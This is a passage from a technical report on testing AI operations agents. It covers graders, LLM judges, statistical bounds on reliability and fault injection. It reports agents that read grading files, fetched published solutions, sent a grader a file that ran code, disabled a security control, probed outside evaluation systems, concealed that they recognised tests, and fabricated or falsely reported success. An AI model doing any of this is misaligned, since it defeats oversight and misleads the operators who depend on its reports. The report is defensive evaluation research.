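| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | No | No |
| DBA-Bench | The database recovers or the fault is gone, within safety limits | Yes | No |
| InfraBench | Checks written for each task pass | In part | Yes |
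| Incident-Arena | Both gates pass | Yes | Yes |

None of the five includes healthy control cases, so the shop has to write its own.

InfraBench shows how much an early check can miss. Across 18 configurations, 91.5% of checks on basic function passed, compared with 80.9% of those on durability and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and in one of them the agents repaired a data service but almost always left the incident marked as open, which some operators would accept. The three percentages also come from different mixes of tasks, so they don't show how the same repairs held up over time. Gao and colleagues also found a less obvious danger in diagnosis. In 13 of the 18 configurations, an agent at least once opened a damaged database before saving a copy of its log. Doing so can destroy the records needed for recovery, so an action that the operator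 lists as "read" may still need a state check.

In DBA-Bench, more than a third of the agents' successful repairs broke a safety limit. Over 848 automated runs, agents found the cause in 32.7%, fixed the problem in 19.6% and fixed it safely in 12.4%. The best automated system repaired 17.9% of problems safely, while human database administrators repaired 93.4% safely. This is strong evidence against letting those agents repair databases alone, but they included systems built on GPT-5.5, which is no longer a leading model.

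A newer benchmark suggests that databases remain hard for agents. *DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 56.24, by an agent running GPT-6 Astra, on 454 cases chosen partly for their difficulty. This score isn't comparable with DBA-Bench's 17.9% because it combines the measured performance of the repaired database with a model's rating of the diagnostic report.

Some benchmarks test only the diagnosis, but even a perfect diagnosis is weak evidence that an agent would choose the right repair. In *ITBench-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' May version of ITBench, models have to give only the cause of each failure, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with 47%. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2Act, a benchmark built from 302 incidents in a demonstration online shop. Given examples of similar incidents, five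 models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. A typical mistake was to restart a service that couldn't look up another service's address, which leaves the lookup broken.

R2Act compares each plan with a list of valid repairs, so its results depend on how complete that list is. A fixed rule that received the true service and fault type produced a valid plan only 59.9% of the time, about the same as the best model, which suggests that the list is demanding. To test the list, Qi and colleagues took the 146 plans it had approved from one model and carried them out on the live system. All 146 restored the service. They didn't test rejected plans, so we don't know whether some of those would also have worked. A grader that measures the repaired system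 avoids this problem. In Incident-Arena, which uses such a grader, 73 trials passed without the full reference fix.

### Where a language model can act as judge

A deterministic check is ordinary code that gives the same verdict for the same state, and an agent can't change that verdict with a persuasive explanation. It suits error rates, pool sizes and missing orders but works badly on free text. Clark and colleagues found that graders that match a diagnosis against fixed labels often reject correct answers because the wording differs. Fu and colleagues tried to grade diagnoses by matching text patterns and gave up because the patterns were too brittle.

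SREGym uses a second language model to grade the diagnosis. This model receives the true cause and answers nine yes-or-no questions, in three groups, about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly, and got the extent of the damage right. A diagnosis needs a score of at least seven ninths to pass, so it can't pass if it misses a whole group. SREGym still grades the repair by checking the system's state.

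Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two judges, and it corrects for agreement expected by chance. If the judges agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share e by chance, kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. SREGym's judge and a human expert had a kappa of 0.90 on 100 diagnoses.

Incident-Arena's judges did much worse at a vaguer task. To find agents that had tried to cheat, Fu and colleagues asked four models to read the agents' runs and score how suspicious they looked. On the same 2,272 trials, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 20.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 28.4% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%. Opus 5 and Astra put 44.4% of trials in the same category. Given how often each used the categories, chance alone would produce about 36.7%, so kappa is (0.444 − 0.367) / (1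 − 0.367), or about 0.12. The judges agreed more on how to rank trials by suspicion, and disagreed mainly on the threshold for flagging one. Opus 5.5 also refused to score 696 of the 3,000 trials.

SREGym gave its judge the correct answer and specific questions about it, which probably explains much of the difference. Agreement between models can't replace human labels, though. Two alternative judges for SREGym reached 0.94 agreement with each other but only 0.70 and 0.76 with the human expert, so they shared some mistakes.

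For the checkout, code should decide whether a run passed. A model judge can grade the agent's explanation or pick out runs for an engineer to read, but its verdict should never turn a failed state check into a pass. InfraBench uses a judge in roughly this way, to review the recorded commands for dangerous ones. Of 16,511 commands, 27 were flagged, including two that switched off a security control across a seven-machine cluster to get past a single faulty rule.

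### Agents that satisfy the check without doing the repair

An agent can pass a weak grader by accident or on purpose. For example, it can remove a backlog by emptying the queue, or make permission errors disappear by granting every account full access. Incident-Arena's safety gate is meant largely to reject such shortcuts. It can reject only the ones its designers anticipated, so Fu and colleagues also had other agents attack each task before release.

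Some agents target the grader. Of InfraBench's 27 flagged commands, 22 were attempts to find or read the grading files. One configuration ran the grading script and read the reward files, and another downloaded the published solution twice. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 sent the grading server a data file that ran the agent's code when the server opened it.

In a similar case at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model taking a cybersecurity test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. AISI found that a setup error had made the test impossible to solve. The early Incident-Arena task was also defective, because its instructions left out what the agent had to submit. An agent is more likely to cheat on a test that nobody can pass honestly, which gives the shop another reason to run a known correct fix first.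 The grader, its expected values and the list of genuine orders should also be on a machine that the agent can't access with its credentials.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest pass may be misleading if the agent behaves more carefully when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. A copied checkout with invented customers would give an agent many clues that it is being tested.

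The agent's messages don't reliably show whether it has noticed. In the same tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports signs from its pre-release tests of models that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

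It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The shop therefore doesn't know how much to correct its pass rate.

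The shop should count a harmful change in testing as a failure even if the agent believed the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An operations agent could make the same mistake about a live database.

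The shop can make its tests harder to recognise, as Fu and colleagues do by keeping their instructions short and removing formatting and phrases typical of AI writing. A more direct safeguard is to grade live repairs with the same data and scope checks while people still approve each one. If the agent proposes to delete genuine orders more often on the live checkout than in comparable tests, the test results are too optimistic, and the approvers can still stop the deletions.

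## How many test runs a claim of reliability needs

Suppose the checkout agent passes nine of its ten test runs. An agent that is right 90% of the time saves work while an engineer reads every plan. Once nobody reads the plans, the shop needs to know how often the agent will get through a day or month of incidents without a mistake, and how many test runs are needed to support that estimate.

### Average success and success every time

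Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the average success rate on a single try. Some also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is useful when somebody can pick the best attempt. An operations agent gets one attempt at each incident, and trying again doesn't restore orders it has already deleted. For such an agent, pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, is more suitable. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k = p^k. At 90% per run, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while pass@8 is above 99.99%. With 13 incidents a day, the agent would handle all of the shop's incidents successfully on about one day in four.

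These figures assume that every case is equally hard. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds of incident, and the agent always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. The average success rate is still 90%, but pass^8 is also 90%, because the shop calculates it for each kind and then takes the average. The shop can remove the tenth kind from the operating envelope. If the agent fails one time in ten on every kind, there is no single kind to remove. The shop can only tell the two situations apart by running the same case several times.

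*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the gap on current models. Its benchmark has 544 elementary questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions, and 18 models each attempted every question six times. The paper estimates pass^4 as the share of possible sets of four tries, drawn from the six, that contain only successes. If one of the six tries fails, 5 of the 15 possible sets exclude it, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

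The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 answers in a row, averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind over 16. About half of the average shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The percentages don't carry over to the checkout, because the benchmark involves no tools and uses only questions that some model had already failed. The widening gap does carry over, because it follows from the arithmetic of requiring every answer to be correct.

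In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA (165 tasks that involve web browsing and files) and τ-bench (26 customer-service tasks with verified answers). They measured each agent's outcome consistency by calculating (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results over all tasks.

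Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the shop should read this score only alongside the success rate. With only five runs per task, an agent that had a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2, even though its true consistency is zero.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Order matters for the checkout because clearing the queue before rolling back the release would let new duplicates build up.

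The newest models in that study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, no longer lead, and the plateau may not have lasted. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2 on Kelly and colleagues' 16-answer measure. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues have a good argument for demanding more of an agent as it gains autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without a reviewer.

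### The zero-failure bound

For harmful changes, the shop will want to see no failures at all in testing. The number of clean runs it needs depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out. Call that rate ε. If runs are independent, an agent that fails at rate ε gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n. The shop chooses a small probability δ of being misled by luck, usually 5%, and requires that

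(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For a 5% failure rate, n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = −2.996/−0.0513 ≈ 58.4, which rounds up to 59. At 95% confidence, n is approximately 3/ε, where ε is the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Time at 400 runs a month | Runs needed with one failure | Time at 400 runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 days | 93 | 7 days |
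| 1% | 299 | 3 weeks | 473 | 5 weeks |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1.5 months | 947 | 2.4 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.5 months | 4,742 | 12 months |

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use this formula to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten approved actions. Ten clean runs cannot rule out failure rates of up to 25.9%, so they are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the next run fails. That chance would be one in 12, or 8.3%, if the shop had considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand.

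The test can also reject a decent agent. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. An agent would need a failure rate of about 0.18% to have a 90% chance of passing, far below the 5% that the test rules out.

A single failure raises the requirement by more than half. The general method is the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, apply to control software that they can test only from outside. It finds the failure rate at which so few failures would have a probability of just δ. With one failure, the shop adds the probability of exactly one failure to that of none:

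(1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n−1) ≤ δ.

The shop has to choose between the two columns before it starts. If it plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 whenever it sees one failure, an agent with a 5% failure rate would pass about 7.5% of the time. Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce 59 clean runs in a row. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 5% failure rate would need 392 approvals on average to do so. They present this as a drawback of their rule, but it also means that the rule would eventually promote an agent it was meant to hold back.

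### When clean runs count for less

The formula treats every run as new information, but repeated runs of the same task can add little. Kaya and colleagues had AI agents work on live databases, running 432 trials for each database engine under each permission setup. These trials covered only 36 task instances (12 tasks in three wordings each), which four models each attempted with three random seeds. In 94% to 96% of cases, the outcome was the same for every seed.

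For MySQL, treating the 432 trials as independent gives a 95% interval of 12.2% to 19.0% for the share that ended in permanent data loss. Resampling whole task instances widens the interval to 7.2% to 25.0%, about what 63 independent trials would give. This interval is still too narrow, because results were almost the same across the three wordings of each task, and Kaya and colleagues estimate that there were only about a dozen independent units. If an agent passed all 432 trials, treating them as independent would appear to rule out failure rates above 0.7%, but 12 independent units would rule out only rates above 22%.

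A few repeats per case are enough to find unsteady behaviour. After that, testing a new kind of incident is more useful than another repeat. How the cases differ also matters. Kelly and colleagues changed names, ordering or images within each family of questions, and a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in that family. Changes of this kind probably add more evidence than rewording the same alert.

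A clean run is evidence about one combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. The shop would need seven and a half months to collect 2,995 live runs, but 16 of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* came out in the four months before its publication. The model can also change without any action by the shop, as happened during that study when Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Settings also affect results. Three leading models scored 18 to 20 points lower on the 16-answer measure at low reasoning effort. After any such change, the shop has to start a new count or justify carrying over part of the old one.

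The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software has no reliability apart from its environment, and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A random sample can miss rare cases, such as the look-alike orders that occur in one incident in 200.

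Testing look-alike orders directly takes far fewer runs than random sampling. If the agent handles 59 varied cases correctly, the shop can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more on these orders. Since they make up an estimated one in 200 incidents, they would then add at most 0.025 percentage points to the overall harmful-change rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.025% by random sampling would take about 12,000 runs. The shop should check the one-in-200 estimate against its incident log, because the saving depends on it.

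Taneja and Weber note that clean runs under human review leave out the plans the reviewer rejected, so they may be evidence about the reviewer more than the agent. Suppose the agent proposes 300 repairs and an engineer rejects six that would have deleted genuine orders. The remaining 294 clean runs seem to rule out a harmful-change rate above about 1%. But the agent proposed harmful changes in six of 300 runs, or 2%, and the data are compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. The review period is useful evidence only if the shop counts the six rejected proposals as failures.

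### How small risks add up

The bound applies to a single run, but the shop will have 4,800 runs a year. If each run causes harm with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful run in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Harmful-change rate | Expected per month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 87% | Nearly 100% |
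| 0.1% | 0.4 | 33% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 4% | 38% |

An agent that barely meets the strictest target in the earlier table is therefore almost certain to damage something within a year. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the shop would need a rate of about one harmful change in 94,000 runs. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 280,000 clean runs, or 58 years' worth of incidents. The same ratio holds for any period, so showing a 5% chance per month with the same confidence would take 58 months' worth of clean runs. The shop should therefore decide how many harmful changes it can tolerate and calculate the required rate per run from that.

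The more workflows a company certifies, the more likely it is to pass one that is unreliable. If it certifies 100 separately at 95% confidence, Taneja and Weber expect about five to pass wrongly. That estimate assumes the worst case, in which every workflow's failure rate is exactly the one the test is meant to rule out. Even so, a company with many agents should require more evidence for each.

### Harm that takes several steps

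Some harm requires a sequence of successful steps. In the PocketOS incident, the agent had to find a credential and then use it to call a deletion route. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what tests of the separate steps establish about the whole sequence. It covers dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, so a "success" is undesirable and a "clean sheet" is a record in which the agent never passed a step. The paper bounds the chance that an agent completes such a task, but not the chance of ordinary operational faults, which a single wrong step can cause.

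The evaluator sets up the system as it would look just before each step and lets the agent try that step several times. The chance of completing the whole task, as estimated from these results, depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. Suppose each of k steps succeeds with a small probability p, and the agent has B attempts, each at one step. If every failure sends it back to the start, it completes the task with probability about B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the probability is about (Bp)^k / k!, which grows much faster with B.

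Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task with a record of ten failed attempts at each step. If failures erase all progress, the record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only ten attempts. The shop therefore has good reason to give every run a fresh workspace, because a saved credential or note would let the next run continue where the last one stopped.

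These figures assume that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, but the tests don't check this. They also assume there is no other route to the harm, such as the old API route in the PocketOS incident.

### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation has long had a more severe version of the shop's 58-year problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

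Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over its 30-year life.

Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most frequent ones appear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, raising the average time between failures 3.6-fold took almost 12 times as much total testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the software has to run for a long time afterwards before anyone can trust it. The same applies to rewriting an agent's prompt after a failure.

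Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The checkout qualifies because it has only 13 incidents a day. If each test takes an hour, 20 copies of the checkout could complete 2,995 runs in under a week. They could complete 280,000 in about 19 months, but the shop would never find that many different realistic incidents, and repeating a few hundred of them would run into the clustering problem.

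Another response is to combine testing with earlier evidence. If the shop counts 200 clean runs on the previous model in full, it needs only 99 more to rule out a 1% failure rate. If it counts them at half weight, it needs 199. Choosing the weight is difficult because no formula determines how similar two models are. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining sources of evidence helps, but conclude that it doesn't help enough to reach the most extreme reliability targets.

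Mathematical proof can reduce the number of test runs needed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, prove that a program behaves correctly on some of its inputs and sample only the rest. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, this took up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Their tool works on deterministic programs, so it couldn't verify a language model. The shop could still use proof to check the ordinary code around the model, such as a rule that blocks any run from deleting more than five orders.

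An agent and a separate guard that each fail in 1% of runs would fail together once in 10,000 runs only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can demonstrate independence at very low failure rates. A vague alert, for example, could mislead both the agent and a second model that checks its work. Independence is easier to defend when the guard is a simple fixed limit, because the limit doesn't interpret the alert.

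Limiting the damage from each failure also lowers the reliability that the tests must establish, because the shop can tolerate a higher failure rate. Taneja and Weber don't accept any number of clean runs as sufficient for an action that can't be undone. They always require approval for 13 of their 33 classes of action, including deployments and destructive commands. For the checkout, this would probably mean that a person has to approve release rollbacks and queue deletions. That seems too strict for a deletion that first saves a copy, but reasonable for one that doesn't.

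The shop can also increase the agent's exposure in stages. After n clean runs, the shop can rule out failure rates above about 3/n, so the next n runs should produce at most about three harmful changes on average. After 59 clean tests, the agent could handle 60 incidents without approval on a few small storefronts. If the limit of five deleted orders holds, the expected loss is at most about 15 orders. If those runs are also clean, the agent could handle the next 120 incidents with the same maximum expected loss, and so on.

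The shop would pause at the first harmful change it noticed, but it may not learn of a lost order until a customer complains, so it should plan for all 15. Large storefronts and broader permissions need a separate count of test runs, starting from zero.

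## Failure injection: breaking tools and systems during a run

Failure injection means deliberately breaking a tool, a dependency or a system to see how the agent behaves. In the shop's tests, the agent has to repair a bad release that breaks the checkout, but its own tools keep working. The faults covered here disrupt the agent's own run during that repair. In a live run, the deployment tool may time out, the error rates may be ten minutes old, or an engineer may be editing the same setting. An agent can then choose the right repair and still do damage because it misjudges what a failed tool call did.

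### Faults to inject

The table lists eight faults for the checkout workflow, with an outcome the shop could accept for each. Telemetry means the metrics and logs a system produces about itself.

| Fault | How the shop can inject it | Main danger | Acceptable ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the change took effect | Let the deletion run, then drop the reply | Agent deletes again | Confirm the first result, then continue |
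| Partial write | Stop the deletion after 20 of 40 entries | Agent starts over or declares success | Delete only the remaining duplicates |
| Stale or missing telemetry | Return error rates from ten minutes ago | Agent rolls back a healthy release | Wait for fresh data or escalate |
| Expired credentials | Revoke the token after the release rollback | Agent looks for another token | Escalate |
| Renamed field | Change the name of the pool-size setting | Agent guesses and changes the wrong setting | Look up the new name or escalate |
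| Crash halfway | Kill the agent after the release rollback | Restarted agent repeats finished steps | Check the current state, then continue |
| Someone else changes the same object | Change the pool size between the agent's read and its write | Agent overwrites an engineer's work | Read again or escalate |
| Rollback that fails | Stop the old release from starting on half the servers | Two releases run side by side | Escalate and report the mixed state |

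### The procedure from chaos engineering

Chaos engineering introduces controlled failures into a service to find its weaknesses before customers do. The shop can apply it to an agent in six steps.

1. State the expected steady behaviour. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) defines this as a measured value and a threshold that a script can check. For the checkout, it could be that 99% of purchases succeed and every genuine order stays in the queue.
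2. Predict the result, such as "after a timeout, the agent will find out what the first request did before it sends another".
3. Inject one fault. With two at once, the shop couldn't easily tell which one caused the damage.
4. Limit exposure. The shop should start on its copy of the checkout, and move to one small live storefront only while people still approve each change. Running experiments in production is a core principle of chaos engineering, but *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice, found relatively few sources that discuss it.
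5. Set an abort condition. On a live storefront, the test should stop as soon as a genuine order disappears or purchases fall below the threshold.
6. Compare the result with runs of the same case without the fault.

Measuring the effect of an injected fault takes more than one clean run. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a clean run. The difference is 3.7 percentage points and could be chance, but an evaluator who assumed that clean runs always agree would attribute mismatches in about 40% of runs to the timeout.

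The shop can reduce this noise by keeping everything except the fault constant. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a clean run, then replays the run with one response changed. After the developer makes a fix, it injects the same fault at the same point to check whether the fix worked. As with recorded incidents, replayed responses work only for the agent's reads.

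The shop should also log whether each fault fired. When Kraishan removed a tool the agent was expected to use, the agent called it in only 71% of runs. The other runs don't show how the agent handles the fault.

### A deletion that runs twice

Suppose 40 orders each appear twice in the queue. The agent asks the queue service to delete one entry for each of the 40 order numbers. The service does so, but the network drops its reply and the agent sees only a timeout. The agent sends the same request again, and the service deletes the remaining entry for each order. The shop has lost 40 valid orders, although the checkout works and the alert has cleared.

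A timeout means only that no reply arrived. The request may never have run, may have finished, or may still be waiting to run. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry as justified in two situations: there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or the service guarantees that repeating the request won't repeat its effect.

Checking the queue before retrying works if the first request has already run. The agent finds one entry per order and stops. But if the first request is still waiting, the agent sees all 80 entries and sends a second request. Both then run, and the shop loses the same 40 orders.

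An idempotency key, a token that makes a repeated request take effect only once, also covers the waiting request. The agent attaches a key, such as "run-212-clean-queue", to its first request, and the service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without deleting anything. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that saves the key in the same database transaction as the change, so a crash can't leave one without the other. A copy of the request that arrives while the first is still running waits for the first to finish.

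Deletions have an even simpler protection. If each queue entry has a permanent ID, the agent can specify the 40 entries to delete by ID. Repeating that request does nothing because those entries no longer exist.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents make the same change twice. It covers 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and deployment, and checks each run against a complete record of the changes that took effect. When a change had succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the first request was still in progress, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. The figure rose to 74% when the network delivered a request twice, which produces no error for the agent to notice.

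Li also proves that no strategy based only on checking can be safe without a known limit on how long a request may stay in progress. If an agent always retries after some finite wait, a slower request can still arrive later. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced the correct single effect in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service accepted keys, agents produced the correct single effect in 92% of runs, in under a minute.

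The remaining errors came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Liu and colleagues found that a misleading label alone can make a model choose the wrong key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called an invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two related models always chose correctly. The shop should therefore have ordinary software assign the key and keep it the same for every retry.

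It should also check whether its software libraries retry failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, automatic retries without keys cut the share of runs with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate had happened before the model saw any error. Every instruction in these tests asked for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could resolve.

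### Agents miss faults that look like normal data

In Kraishan's tests, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where nothing was wrong. Telling two of the models to check every tool result made no clear difference.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents report after a fault. They ran four agents 2,100 times on 30 tasks that used real files and databases, and injected nine kinds of fault. The agents gave a correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 6% to 26%. The rate of these fabricated answers depended more on the kind of fault than on the model.

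| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

One agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total for the whole table. The correct total was 48,750. An agent that received half of the order queue could likewise report that the whole queue had no duplicates.

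Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a stronger model with code that checks the figures in the agent's answer against the tools' output. This raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. The check can't detect incomplete tool output, because if a tool returns only half the rows, a correct sum of those rows still passes. To catch that, the shop needs a second source, such as a separate count of the entries in the queue.

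Retries help with only some faults. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents, and adding retries to the weakest raised its success on timeouts from three cases in ten to all ten. Its success on stale data stayed at three or four in ten with every fix they tried. For stale data, a simple software rule may be more effective, such as rejecting any error rate more than two minutes old.

Most of the models in these three studies are small or older, so the best current agents may do better. But extra reasoning won't necessarily help. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed fewer faults and recovered about as often.

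There is less evidence about crashes. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, restarted agents from 12 saved states in which an earlier attempt had failed. Success rates on separate test runs ranged from 1.4% to 8.3%, but 487 of the 864 attempts failed because the model didn't follow the test's protocol, so agents may be better at recovering than these rates suggest. Consistency was again no sign of success. One model's repeated trials agreed on the best recovery method 85.4% of the time, but only because every method had failed equally.

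None of these studies injects a competing change by an engineer or a rollback that fails, so the shop has to write those tests itself. A competing change could occur when the agent reads a pool size of 50, an engineer raises it to 80, and the agent then sets it to 60. The shop can prevent this overwrite with a conditional write, which takes effect only if the setting still has the value the agent read.

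### The fault-robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues summarise the effect of faults in one number:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, with a maximum of 1.

If the checkout agent succeeds in 95 of 100 clean runs and 76 of 100 runs with faults, its ratio is 76/95, or 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault. Most of the 15 models they tested scored close to 1 on the customer-service tasks, and scores on the web and file tasks were also high.

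This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the agents saw far fewer faults than the 20% injection rate suggests. In the published code, the software around the tool makes up to three attempts to recover from a fault before it returns anything to the agent, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore sees a fault in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a run with ten calls, the chance of seeing at least one fault is 19%, compared with 89% if every injected fault reached the agent.

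The faults were also easy to handle. About 90% of them were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, which an agent can easily detect. The code returns each fault without running the tool, so a timeout always means that nothing happened and a retry is safe. So an agent could get a perfect score even if it would delete the 40 valid orders.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, got a very different result with lasting faults. They drew their mix of faults, 91.3% of them permanent, from 57,240 public discussions of software that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Across 1,350 runs, a third of which had these faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40. The larger of the two models did not keep a larger share of its score than the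 smaller one.

The true figure for a live service probably lies between these results. People are more likely to report a permanent fault than one that disappears, so public discussions exaggerate how common permanent faults are. Both models were also open-weight and well behind the best available. When a necessary tool stays broken, the task may be impossible, so a low score doesn't necessarily show that the agent behaved badly.

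### What a pass should mean

The ratio of runs completed with faults to runs completed without them can favour the more dangerous agent. Suppose two agents each complete 95 of 100 runs without faults. With faults, the first completes 76 of 100 and correctly escalates the other 24. The second completes 86 but deletes valid orders in the other 14. The second agent has the better ratio, 0.91 to 0.80, but the first is much safer to run without approval.

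A run with an injected fault should therefore pass if the agent completes the task, stops safely or escalates correctly, and leaves no unexplained change behind. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. They list endless retries and late escalation as failures, so the shop needs to limit both attempts and time. It should also decide in advance which faults, such as a brief network error, the agent must overcome without escalating.

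An unexplained change is one that the permitted repair doesn't account for, or that the agent doesn't report when it hands over the case. The grader has to find these changes in the system's state. In Li's study, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they caused a duplicate.

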